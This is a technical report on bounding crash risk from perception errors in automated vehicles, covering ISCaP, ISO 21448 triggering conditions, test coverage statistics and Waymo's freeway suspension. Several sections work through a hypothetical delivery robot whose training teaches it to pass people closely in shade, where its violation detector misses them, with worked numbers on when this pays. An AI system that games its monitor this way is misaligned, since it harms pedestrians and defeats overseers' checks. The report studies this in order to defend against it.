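The "hazardous misperception pattern" links perception errors to crashes. It pairs a driving situation in which a wrong move would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would lead to that move. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across traffic. Missing an oncoming vehicle in one frame makes no difference, but if the detector misses it for long enough, the car will turn in front of it. Engineers use analysis and simulation to work out how long that is.

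The bound adds up the patterns:

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ residual + Σ (crash rate × misperception rate × exposure).

For each pattern, the factors are:

- **Exposure:** the probability that a state ends a drive through the situation, such as an approach to a stopped car.
- **Misperception rate:** the probability that such a drive contains the dangerous sequence of errors.
- **Crash rate:** the probability that a drive with both the situation and the errors ends in a crash.

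The product is exact if engineers measure the misperception rate within the situation and the crash rate within drives that contain the errors. Averages over all driving can give the wrong answer. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They multiply similar factors and include the probability of an injury as a further factor. They warn that trucks can be harder to track and that a collision with a truck may cause different injuries, so perception and injury are not independent.

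Suppose that 10% of encounters involve trucks and the rest involve cars, and that the detector misses 5% of trucks but 0.5% of cars. Suppose also that 80% of collisions with trucks and 20% of collisions with cars injure someone. If every miss leads to a collision, multiplying the average miss rate by the average injury rate gives 2.5 injuries per 1,000 encounters, whereas calculating the injuries for trucks and cars separately and adding them gives 4.9.

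The residual covers dangerous misperceptions that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues mention that it could be based on a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% is a share of crashes, so engineers would still have to convert it into a probability per state. The list also describes crashes by human drivers. Salay and colleagues explicitly assume that these data apply to automated driving, but a detector might make errors that people rarely make, such as overlooking a stopped truck in plain view for ten seconds.

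Within each situation, it must also be true that no misperception outside the pattern can cause a crash. Engineers can test this by simulating random drives through the situation and checking that the pattern appears in every drive that ends in a crash caused by misperception.

Misperception rates vary with rain, light and vehicle colour, so ISCaP breaks each rate down by such conditions. It then adds up the rates for a given situation, weighting each by how often its condition occurs in that situation. A separate analysis has to find the conditions that matter.

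Detectors work on single frames, so the argument needs an error rate per frame. Salay and colleagues call this a "risk-aware" metric because it counts only errors that belong to a dangerous pattern. For a stopped car ahead, the metric is the share of frames in which the detector misses the car directly in front, regardless of errors on other objects. The printed formula counts the frames without the dangerous error, but their tables report miss rates.

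### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. They used PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in laser scans, and data from KITTI, a set of recordings of summer daytime driving in and around a small German city. They considered only missed detections and assumed that a detected car's position and speed were correct. The left turn that Sadeghi and colleagues found shows how much this can leave out.

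The analysis combines physics with simulation to find how many missed frames cause a crash. The car starts at 40 km/h and brakes gently to stop 4 metres behind the stationary vehicle. In the worst case, it stops braking and accelerates when it is 19.65 metres from the vehicle and has slowed to about 7.9 metres per second. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration, it is travelling at about 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, which is roughly the distance its emergency braking needs.

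At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The car also has a tracker, which keeps each object until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames. This number depends on the brakes and the tracker, so the same detector in a different car would need a new calculation.

An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the miss rate per frame and the misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

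Σ (from k = 14 to 55) C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. Salay and colleagues calculated this separately for crowded scenes, which they defined as having more than ten objects within 40 metres. They used a 99% confidence interval to turn measured rates into bounds.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
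| Measured miss rate per frame | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate per frame | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on 14 or more misses in an approach | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

The weighted sum gives the misperception rate:

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ ≈ 9.98 × 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 approach in 10,000. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. At 40 km/h the car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so 1.11/500 ≈ 0.0022 of all states end an approach.

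They set the crash rate to 1, which is cautious because some sequences with 14 or more misses, such as two separate runs of nine, would not cause a crash. In highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the simulations ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. This situation differs from approaching a stopped car, but the result suggests that a crash rate of 1 may overstate the risk several times over.

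The product is 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state, plus a residual that Salay and colleagues leave open. The number looks small partly because a state lasts only a tenth of a second. With a stopped car every 500 metres and a crash in 1 approach out of 10,000, the bound allows a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The evidence in the case study cannot rule out that crash rate, although the bound doesn't predict it.

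### How far the bound depends on its premises

Salay and colleagues did not calculate how the bound changes when the premises fail, but it can be calculated from their tables. Crowded scenes make up about 4% of scenes but contribute 89% of the bound. If the car always drove in crowded scenes, the misperception rate would be 2.06 × 10⁻³ and the bound would rise about 20-fold, to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per state.

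The detector missed the car ahead in 3 of 67 crowded frames, a slightly lower rate than in ordinary scenes. The bound is higher because 67 frames is a very small sample. If the same miss rate had been measured over 1,479 crowded frames, the overall bound would be about a ninth of its published value. The 20-fold rise therefore reflects uncertainty about the detector in crowds, and the evidence for a car driven only in crowds would come from those 67 frames.

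The other premise is that misses in successive frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars. They expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame, and they leave a separate formula for such cars to future work.

In the extreme case, one missed frame always means that the detector misses every frame. Then 14 misses are as likely as one, and the misperception rate is

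0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 ≈ 0.070,

about 700 times the published figure. Even this is not the worst possibility. At a miss rate of 0.070, an approach of 55 frames contains 3.85 misses on average. If the misses always came in groups of exactly 14, then 3.85/14, or 27%, of approaches could contain such a group without changing the average.

| Assumption | Approaches with 14 or more misses, at most | Bound per state | Distance per crash at the bound |
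|---|---|---|---|
| As in the case study | 1 in 10,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 km |
| All scenes crowded | 1 in 490 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 240 km |
| One miss means all missed | 1 in 14 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 km |
| Misses grouped in the worst way | 1 in 4 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 km |

No real detector is likely to be as bad as the last two rows, but a small amount of correlation is enough to invalidate the bound. Suppose the detector always misses 1 stopped car in 1,000, perhaps an oddly shaped trailer, and otherwise behaves as in the case study. The misperception rate rises 11-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0011. The miss rate per frame rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little for a test on 1,479 frames to reveal.

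Long runs of misses occur in practice. Kaul and colleagues found that a perception system missed a real vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or 160 frames. The system missed 44% of cars across that dataset, but if misses were independent at that rate, 160 in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. In another recording, the system missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds at two frames a second. Kaul and colleagues count a vehicle as missed if the system places its centre more than 2 metres away, so some of these misses may be position errors, but a position error lasting 16 seconds is also not independent from frame to frame.

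Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied ISCaP to the same situation with a camera-based detector. They used the single-frame miss rate, 0.23, directly as the misperception rate and obtained a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, about 2,300 times the figure of Salay and colleagues. The higher single-frame miss rate accounts for a factor of 3.3, and leaving out the 14-frame pattern accounts for the remaining factor of 700.

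The shortcut is not necessarily cautious. If a detector misses each frame independently with probability 0.23, about 40% of 55-frame approaches would contain at least 14 misses. Requiring many misses gives strong protection only when the per-frame miss rate is well below 14/55, or about 25%.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from a safety target to a requirement on the detector. Its example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Under the safety analysis, it may miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. This target is half an earlier figure because it already assumes an average exposure of two signs per flight. The system takes 12 images during an approach and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images, and misses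 are independent between images, the system would fail to confirm about 0.5 signs in 10,000, which is well within the target.

If the detector instead missed the same 10% of signs in every image, it would meet the requirement for single images but fail on 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target rate. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but replies that the assumption only helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic, dependent images. One of those requirements is the original target of 2 in 10,000, so a test of whole approaches would expose a detector that always misses the same signs. But such a test needs many thousands of approaches, and a target for single images is attractive largely because it is easier to test.

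### When the policy depends on the detector

Exposure in the case study comes from the distance between intersections, so it does not depend on the detector. Salay and colleagues expect this to hold generally, unless the driving policy explicitly takes account of the detector's weaknesses. Their example is a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there. Avoiding those roads makes the car safer because it meets the difficult situation less often.

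An agent optimized against a detector may come to depend on the same weaknesses in a harmful way. This can happen without anyone programming the dependence or knowing what the weaknesses are.

A car's planner uses the detector's output to avoid crashes, so the car gains nothing when the detector misses a stopped vehicle. In the delivery robot's training, the detector triggers the penalty, so the robot saves time without a penalty when the detector misses a close pass. Training can therefore give the robot an incentive to pass close to people where its detector fails, while a car has no such incentive to seek out stopped vehicles that its detector misses.

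Suppose the robot's detector misses 40% of close passes in low sun and 0.6% at other times. Under the reference policy, 1% of close passes happen in low sun, so the overall miss rate is

0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.006 ≈ 0.01,

the 1% from the original example. Suppose training then makes the robot cautious in good light and careless in low sun, until half of its close passes happen in low sun. The miss rate rises to about 20%. If the robot makes as many close passes as before, missed violations become 20 times as frequent, although the detector has not changed and engineers measured its miss rate correctly in both conditions. If the robot also makes twice as many close passes, they become 40 times as frequent.

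This also weakens a common argument for layers of protection. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the failure rate of the driving policy largely determines the accident rate. In the model, it makes little difference if the policy fails more often after a perception error, because perception errors are rare and both failures have to happen in the same hazardous situation. The layers protect well if the two failures coincide only by chance, but training the policy against the detector can make them coincide more often, because a risky move earns the most reward where the detector misses it.

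Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of conditions from general sources, such as weather records for rain or sales figures for vehicle colours. These sources cannot show when a robot passes close to someone. For example, the sun may be low for an hour a day, but the robot may make half of its close passes during that hour.

ISCaP has a practical advantage that depends on the same premise. When engineers retrain a detector, they need to measure only its new error rates, and can keep the exposure and the rest of the argument. They can't assume this for a policy trained against the detector, because a new detector has different weaknesses and further training may move the policy towards them. The operator would have to measure the exposure again under the new policy, using a source independent of the detector.

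## Triggering conditions, met by chance and sought out

Engineers have to find the conditions in which a detector fails before they can measure how often a system meets them. Low sun was easy to count because the invented example had already named it as such a condition.

The car industry has a standard for this work, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers shorten the title to SOTIF. The standard deals with vehicles that cause harm even though every part works as designed, while the older ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

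### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

A functional insufficiency is a weakness that can contribute to dangerous behaviour. ISO includes gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign nobody planned for, and limits on performance, such as a sensor's short range. A triggering condition is something in a scenario that activates the weakness and so starts hazardous behaviour. Behaviour is hazardous if it is behaviour of the whole vehicle and could lead to harm. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes. The weakness is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a car.

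ISO uses the term "output insufficiency" for the error that results when a condition activates a weakness in one part of the vehicle. A detector's miss is one example. A blind spot is the set of harmful cases that share such a condition and that the detector tends to miss.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the delivery robot, an empty pavement at noon is known and harmless. Low sun is known and hazardous once testers have seen the detector fail in it. Two movers carrying a mirror across the pavement may be an unknown hazard, and many scenes that nobody has thought about are harmless. Developers look for the unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the design or restrict its use until the known ones are safe enough.

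*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) illustrates the causal chain with a car that keeps its lane and its distance from traffic. The functional insufficiency is that the car's radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a curve. The radar detects that vehicle late, so the car brakes too late and hits it from behind.

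A curve limits how far ahead a car's radar can detect other vehicles. On a bend of radius r metres, a vehicle d metres ahead along the road appears about d/(2r) radians from straight ahead. If the radar covers 8 degrees (0.14 radians) to each side and the radius is 250 metres, it can detect vehicles only up to 2 × 250 × 0.14 = 70 metres ahead. That may be enough at low speed but not at high speed, so the outcome also depends on how the car drives.

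### Guide words for computer vision

Safety engineers often look for hazards with a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP. They list the quantities that matter in each part of a system and combine each one with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to computer vision. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, the entry that pairs "less" with the number of light sources describes a scene with fewer lights than expected, where the sensor receives too little light from some regions. "More" light sources can overexpose the image or remove shadows that an algorithm relies on.

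Zendel and colleagues report that nine experts spent a year on the analysis and recorded more than 900 hazards. Zendel and colleagues also tested six algorithms that estimate depth from pairs of images, and all the evidence indicated that the listed hazards made performance worse than average. The list therefore describes real difficulties, at least for that kind of algorithm. It doesn't show how often a particular machine will meet them.

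Engineers can adapt such a list to one machine. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, considered a mobile robot with laser sensors and an emergency brake. They started from a drive towards a fixed object in clear weather on dry asphalt, and changed one condition at a time to make causes easier to identify:

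- Heavy snow could shorten the sensors' range until the robot detects the object too late to stop.
- Heavy fog could make the sensors report objects that are not there, so the robot brakes for nothing.
- Heavy rain could make the asphalt slippery and lengthen the stopping distance.

They put heavy snow and heavy rain in the lowest class of exposure. This is reasonable for weather, which no robot can influence, but it would be a poor way to rate shade, which a robot can seek out.

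### Working backwards from a crash

A list of difficult conditions doesn't show which errors are dangerous. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) provides a model of errors over time (STEAM) and a method for deriving the dangerous ones (MoSAFE). As in ISCaP, the aim is to find the pattern of misses that can cause a crash.

STEAM classifies each condition by whether it affects what the sensors receive and whether it affects how hazardous behaviour leads to harm. An obstacle in the lane affects both, the obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, and slippery asphalt affects only how the behaviour leads to harm. STEAM requires a triggering condition to affect what the sensors receive, so wet asphalt would not count as one for a camera-based system, although Expósito Jiménez and colleagues include it.

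Conditions that affect only the detector's input matter especially when a robot is trained against that detector. For example, a shadow across a pedestrian can hide a close pass from the detector without making the pass any slower or harder for the robot.

MoSAFE starts at the crash and works back through the components. In the worked example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes gently for 15 seconds to stop behind a stationary vehicle. An interruption in braking is harmless if the car can still compensate by braking harder. The shortest interruption that can cause a crash lasts 1.97 seconds. If the 15 seconds are divided into 150 steps of a tenth of a second, a crash can occur only if braking is interrupted in at least 19 of them.

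The next component back is the tracker, which stores detected objects. Braking stops whenever the tracker loses the vehicle ahead. The tracker can bridge short gaps in detection but never adds new ones, so it can lose the vehicle for at least 19 steps only if the detector misses the vehicle at least 19 times. Fewer misses cannot cause a crash in this scenario. The calculation assumes perfect measurements of speed and distance and ignores reaction delays.

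The backward reasoning stops at the detector because Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider it infeasible to work out which images make a neural network fail. Instead, they test the detector under different conditions. As in ISCaP, they multiply the probability of a dangerous error pattern in each condition by how often that condition occurs.

The delivery robot's policy can affect both factors. The robot's route affects how often it enters shade, and its angle of approach affects how well the detector can recognise a person there.

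### Finding conditions in driving data

Experts can also start from a detector's unexpected errors. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) used a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Experts drew the first version, in which weather influenced road conditions and lighting, these influenced reflections, and reflections influenced whether the detector missed a vehicle. Misses also depended on whether other objects hid the vehicle or part of it was outside the sensors' view.

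The data came from four laser scanners on a car's roof, mostly on European highways. The paper mentions around twenty thousand instances in one place, but its counts of highway and urban data total about 200,500 points. Adee and colleagues filled in the network's tables from 80% of the data and tested the network on the rest. For each test object, they calculated how unusual the outcome was under the network. They flagged a scene for experts if more than 5% of its objects fell among the most unusual 5% of outcomes. On average, this selected less than 4% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect.

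The experts examined 62 scenes with unusual results for misses and suggested a new condition for 33 of them. These included traffic density, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. The experts also found labelling errors in eight scenes, so the method can uncover problems with the labels as well as the detector.

Adee and colleagues then added some of the suggestions to the network and counted the flagged scenes again. Adding traffic density cut the number by about 25%, and the experts accepted it. Adding vehicle activity, such as whether a vehicle was parked or moving, raised the number by 29%, and they rejected it. Adding the distinction between highway and urban driving cut the number by only 4%, which they considered inconclusive because the data contained 863 urban points and 199,645 highway points.

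Fewer surprises mean the network fits the data better, but they don't prove that dense traffic causes misses. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that a missing variable might explain the link. The urban result matters more for an optimized agent. If the reference policy rarely entered a condition, its data will contain little evidence of how well the detector works there, even if the optimized policy later spends half its time in that condition.

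### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the older standards to trained components. It adds a causal model of their errors, a method for deriving safety requirements, a life cycle for datasets, and measures for use on the road. It covers both AI that performs a vehicle's function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, as the delivery robot's detector does.

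*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such requirements for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. A perception module determines whether the car is on one of these roads, and one requirement is that the module lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the satellite position is off by five metres or the camera images are noisy. ISO/PAS 8800 emphasises linking each safety requirement to the requirements on the data. For example, if the robot's detector must work in shade, the dataset needs enough close passes in shade to train and test it.

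Abbaspour and colleagues also note that a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to service. For the robot, this should apply after retraining either the policy or the detector.

ISO relies on an assurance argument for each project rather than a detailed list of what makes a trained component safe, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. ISO listed ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

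### When the agent can bring the condition about

Sun glare reaches a car's camera by chance, at a rate that depends on the time of day, the weather and the direction of the road. The delivery robot, however, can cross to the shaded side of the street or approach people from the side where the sun is behind them, and its training can reward close passes that the detector misses in those places.

ISO 21448's definitions can accommodate both cases. For ISO, a scenario includes the actions of any actor, and a scene can include the state of the vehicle itself. A shadow that the robot drives into can therefore be a triggering condition. The difficulty lies in estimating how often it will occur. Engineers could ask three questions about every condition they find:

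1. Can the agent bring about the harm under this condition?
2. Does doing so pay, compared with safe behaviour?
3. Would the agent's ordinary exploration come upon it?

The question about reach applies to the condition and the harm together. The robot cannot make it snow, but it can pass people more closely when it snows. The weather still limits how often this matters, because if 1 trip in 1,000 takes place in heavy snow, at most 1 trip in 1,000 can contain a violation that the detector misses in snow. That maximum is ten times the limit on missed violations in the robot's safety argument, so even a condition outside the agent's control needs attention. The maximum is much higher for shade, because the robot can find shade on almost every sunny trip.

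Whether seeking out shade increases the total reward depends on the reward for saving time and the penalty for a reported violation. Suppose that squeezing past a group saves 20 seconds, and a reported violation reduces the reward as much as a 30-second delay. In good light the detector misses 0.6% of close passes, so the average gain is 20 − 0.994 × 30, or about −10 seconds. In shade it misses 40%, and the gain is 20 − 0.6 × 30 = 2 seconds. Seeking out shade therefore increases the reward if reaching it takes less than 2 seconds. A penalty of 34 seconds would remove this incentive.

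Exploration determines whether training ever encounters the opportunity. Suppose training covers 100,000 trips, 10% of which are either early trips or later trips through shade, and the robot makes a close pass on 1% of those. That gives 100 close passes, and the detector fails to report about 40 of them. If a close pass beside movers with a mirror happens once in a million trips, the expected number during training is 0.1, so training will probably never reinforce it.

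The absence of a triggering condition in training is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A robot that has learned to pass people closely in the shade of buildings may do the same in an unlit underpass it has never visited. Software that searches through many possible movements may find a combination that never occurred in training. Researchers can test exploration by planting a known weakness in a checker and seeing whether training finds it.

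If engineers cannot rule out any of these steps, they should not use the condition's frequency under the reference policy. They can instead cautiously assume that every violation happens under that condition. With violations on 1% of trips and a 40% miss rate in shade, that would mean 40 missed violations in 10,000 trips, far above the limit of 1. The operator would then have to improve the detector in shade, keep the robot out of shade, or show by measurement that violations have become much rarer.

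### Three hard cases

Suppose the trained robot spends most of its time in shade. The detector's misses could explain this, but the shaded pavement might also be emptier. Engineers could retrain the robot in a simulator that reports every close pass. If it no longer prefers shade, the misses were probably the cause. They should repeat the training several times, since two runs can produce different policies for reasons unrelated to the detector.

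A vehicle that prefers quick routes, which happen to be dark, would pass this test because it would choose the same routes with a perfect detector. Its safety argument still needs a new exposure figure, though. If dark routes rise from 5% to 30% of trips and the vehicle otherwise behaves the same, misses caused by darkness become six times as frequent. Optimization has changed the exposure without exploiting the detector, and a detector that works better in the dark would solve the problem. This may change, because more time in the dark gives training more opportunities to reinforce violations that go unreported there.

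An outsider might also alter the input, for example by putting up a poster whose pattern makes the detector overlook people standing in front of it. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and refers attacks on vehicle security to ISO/SAE 21434. Traffic statistics cannot predict how often such attacks will happen, because that depends on what attackers want and can do. But if the poster stays up while the robot continues to train on that street, the robot may learn to pass close to people in front of the poster, which would make harm there more frequent. A safety team that leaves the poster entirely to its security colleagues could miss this effect of training.

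### A list that is never complete

None of these methods can show that the list of conditions is complete. Adee and colleagues say this of their own network, even after repeated improvements. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises ISO 21448 for presuming that developers can make specifications complete enough before deployment, although the standard expects them to do so by trial and revision. The paper describes a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its rear half and drove into it, a situation few people would have thought to list.

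Under the standard, developers use other evidence to argue about the remaining risk. ISO asks them to set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given distance based on traffic statistics, and a validation target that supports it, such as a long drive without hazardous behaviour. Separate parts of the standard cover the risk from unknown scenarios and the monitoring of vehicles after release. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If events occur independently at a constant rate, about 3 million kilometres without one would support that target with 95% confidence.

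A long drive can provide evidence about conditions nobody has named, because they occur in the test about as often as they will in service. Statistical estimates of what remains unseen also depend on the test resembling service. For the delivery robot, about 30,000 trips without a missed violation would support the limit of 1 in 10,000, but only if the robot runs the optimized policy on those trips and an observer checks for close passes independently of the detector.

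## What it takes for tests to cover the conditions that matter

The delivery robot's safety argument assumes that the tests covered the conditions that matter. Engineers use the word "coverage" for at least three different claims:

1. Testers tried the detector in every condition on their list.
2. Conditions occurred in the tests as often as they will in operation.
3. Conditions that never occurred in the tests make up only a small share of operation.

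Testing a detector against a list of conditions is a good way to find its weaknesses. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, calls for evidence on every operating scenario the developers have defined. If testers stage 100 close passes in low sun and the detector misses 40, they have found a weakness. But they still don't know how often the robot will pass people closely in low sun, so they can't calculate an overall miss rate. The list also omits any condition nobody thought of. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) reports the view that nobody can fully specify a perception system, so tests of one are generally incomplete.

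Tests in which conditions occur as often as they do in operation give an overall miss rate and, like a long validation drive, include conditions nobody listed. But they are poor at measuring the miss rate in rare conditions. If 1% of close passes happen in low sun, such a test with 1,000 close passes contains about ten in low sun, too few to tell a miss rate of 40% from one of 20%.

Untested conditions can do only limited harm if they are rare. If they occur on 1 trip in 10,000, they can lead to missed violations on at most 1 trip in 10,000, even if the detector always fails in them.

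A safety argument can combine these claims. If each trip falls under exactly one condition, then

share of trips with a missed violation ≤ Σ (share of trips in a condition × rate of missed violations in it) + share of trips in untested conditions.

Testers list the conditions and run tests in each one to measure the rates. Records from operation give each condition's share. The untested share has the same role as the residual in ISCaP.

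### What a test without misses supports

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of harmful cases, and testers try it on n independent ones. The probability that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true miss rate were above 0.1%, the detector would catch all 3,000 cases less than 5% of the time. In this sense, 3,000 cases without a miss bound the miss rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

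If n cases produce no miss, the bound is about 3/n, so a bound of one in a million needs about 3 million cases.

Only harmful cases count towards n. Under the reference policy, 1% of the robot's trips contain a violation, so collecting 3,000 violations takes about 300,000 trips, and collecting 3 million takes about 300 million. Testers could stage close passes with volunteers, but then the testers would decide how often each condition occurs.

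The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 images come from 100 close passes, and the detector tends to miss a person in all the images of a pass or in none, the test gives little more evidence than 100 independent cases would, and the bound is about 3%.

A bound also differs from a best estimate. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors failed to detect a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 representative encounters. They estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The estimate for the sensor that never failed is about 0.1%, but the 95% bound from the same test is 0.3%.

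In an example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the car does not brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testers who treated the whole car as a single unit would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues call trying to prove safety through field tests of a finished vehicle the "approval trap", because testing a reasonably safe vehicle this way would take a large fleet and many years. Testing the sensors separately requires a hundredth of the data, but the resulting estimate is valid only if the sensors fail independently.

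All these figures hold only for the mix of cases that the testers sampled. Suppose the detector misses every close pass beside a mirrored shopfront, and that 1 close pass in 10,000 happens there under the reference policy. A sample of 3,000 close passes would have a 74% chance of containing none of these, and the testers would probably report a bound of 0.1%. That bound would be correct, because the misses beside shopfronts make up only 0.01% of close passes. But if training moved half of the robot's close passes to mirrored shopfronts, the detector would miss at least half of all close passes. The bound carries over to the optimized policy only if something limits how much more often the agent can bring about such a condition.

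### Estimating what the tests have not met

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statisticians' work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the conditions that appeared exactly once to estimate how much the sample missed. If 12 conditions appeared exactly once in 4,000 trips, the probability that the next trip brings a condition not yet seen is about

12 / 4,000 = 0.3%.

To see why this works, consider a condition that occurs on a fraction p of trips. It is absent from all N trips with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so on average it adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the unseen share. It appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, and dividing this by N gives p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is almost the same when p is small. Summing over all conditions shows that the number seen exactly once, divided by N, is a good estimate of the unseen share.

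The method takes little effort because the operator only has to log conditions and does not need to know whether a violation occurred. But the result depends on how the operator defines a condition. Splitting "rain" into light rain on cobbles, heavy rain at dusk and so on produces more conditions that appear only once, which raises the estimate. If nobody records the height of the sun, low sun cannot count as a condition.

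An unseen share of 0.3% is 30 trips in 10,000, while the robot's argument allows missed violations on only 1 in 10,000. If the robot violates the rule on 1% of trips, and violations are no more common in unseen conditions than elsewhere, a detector that fails in every unseen condition would miss an expected 0.3 violations in 10,000 trips, which is within the limit. But training against the detector can make violations more common in unseen conditions. Training can also change how often those conditions occur, so the estimate of the unseen share holds only for the policy that made the trips.

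### Waymo's record and the construction closures

Waymo's driverless taxis in US cities are an example of a system that performs well on average but handles a particular condition badly. The company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, puts the difference at 841 crashes. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

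On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes a video of a car trying to pass a line of police vehicles that was holding back traffic. The DMV called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard because people work there. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and corrective steps. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

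The crash record is strong evidence about the driving Waymo's cars did, weighted by how often they met each condition. It provides little evidence about closed freeway lanes. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that freeway driving was available in only five of Waymo's operating areas, and a count of injury crashes leaves out incursions that injure nobody.

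The suspension is evidence that the cars mishandled a known condition more than once, even after corrective steps. It does not show that they are less safe than human drivers overall, or that they made a perception error. The DMV's stated reasons concern where the cars drove. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, relied on an outdated map, or detected the closure and planned badly.

A claim about closures has to be tested on encounters with closures. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter at most 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters in which no car entered the closure, however many miles the cars had driven elsewhere.

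### The data that AMLAS asks for

Developers can guard against misleading averages by setting requirements for individual conditions before they collect any data. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method for building the safety case of a trained component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its four criteria for data and apply them to a detector of stop signs on British roads:

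- Relevant data resemble what the system will meet. The images in the example came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads do not have.
- Complete data include the conditions that could affect the detector. The example lists six features, such as rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, and asks for images of every viable combination.
- Accurate data have correct labels. The box around a stop sign must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
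- Balanced data contain enough examples of each class. The developers had too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs, so they merged these signs into one class.

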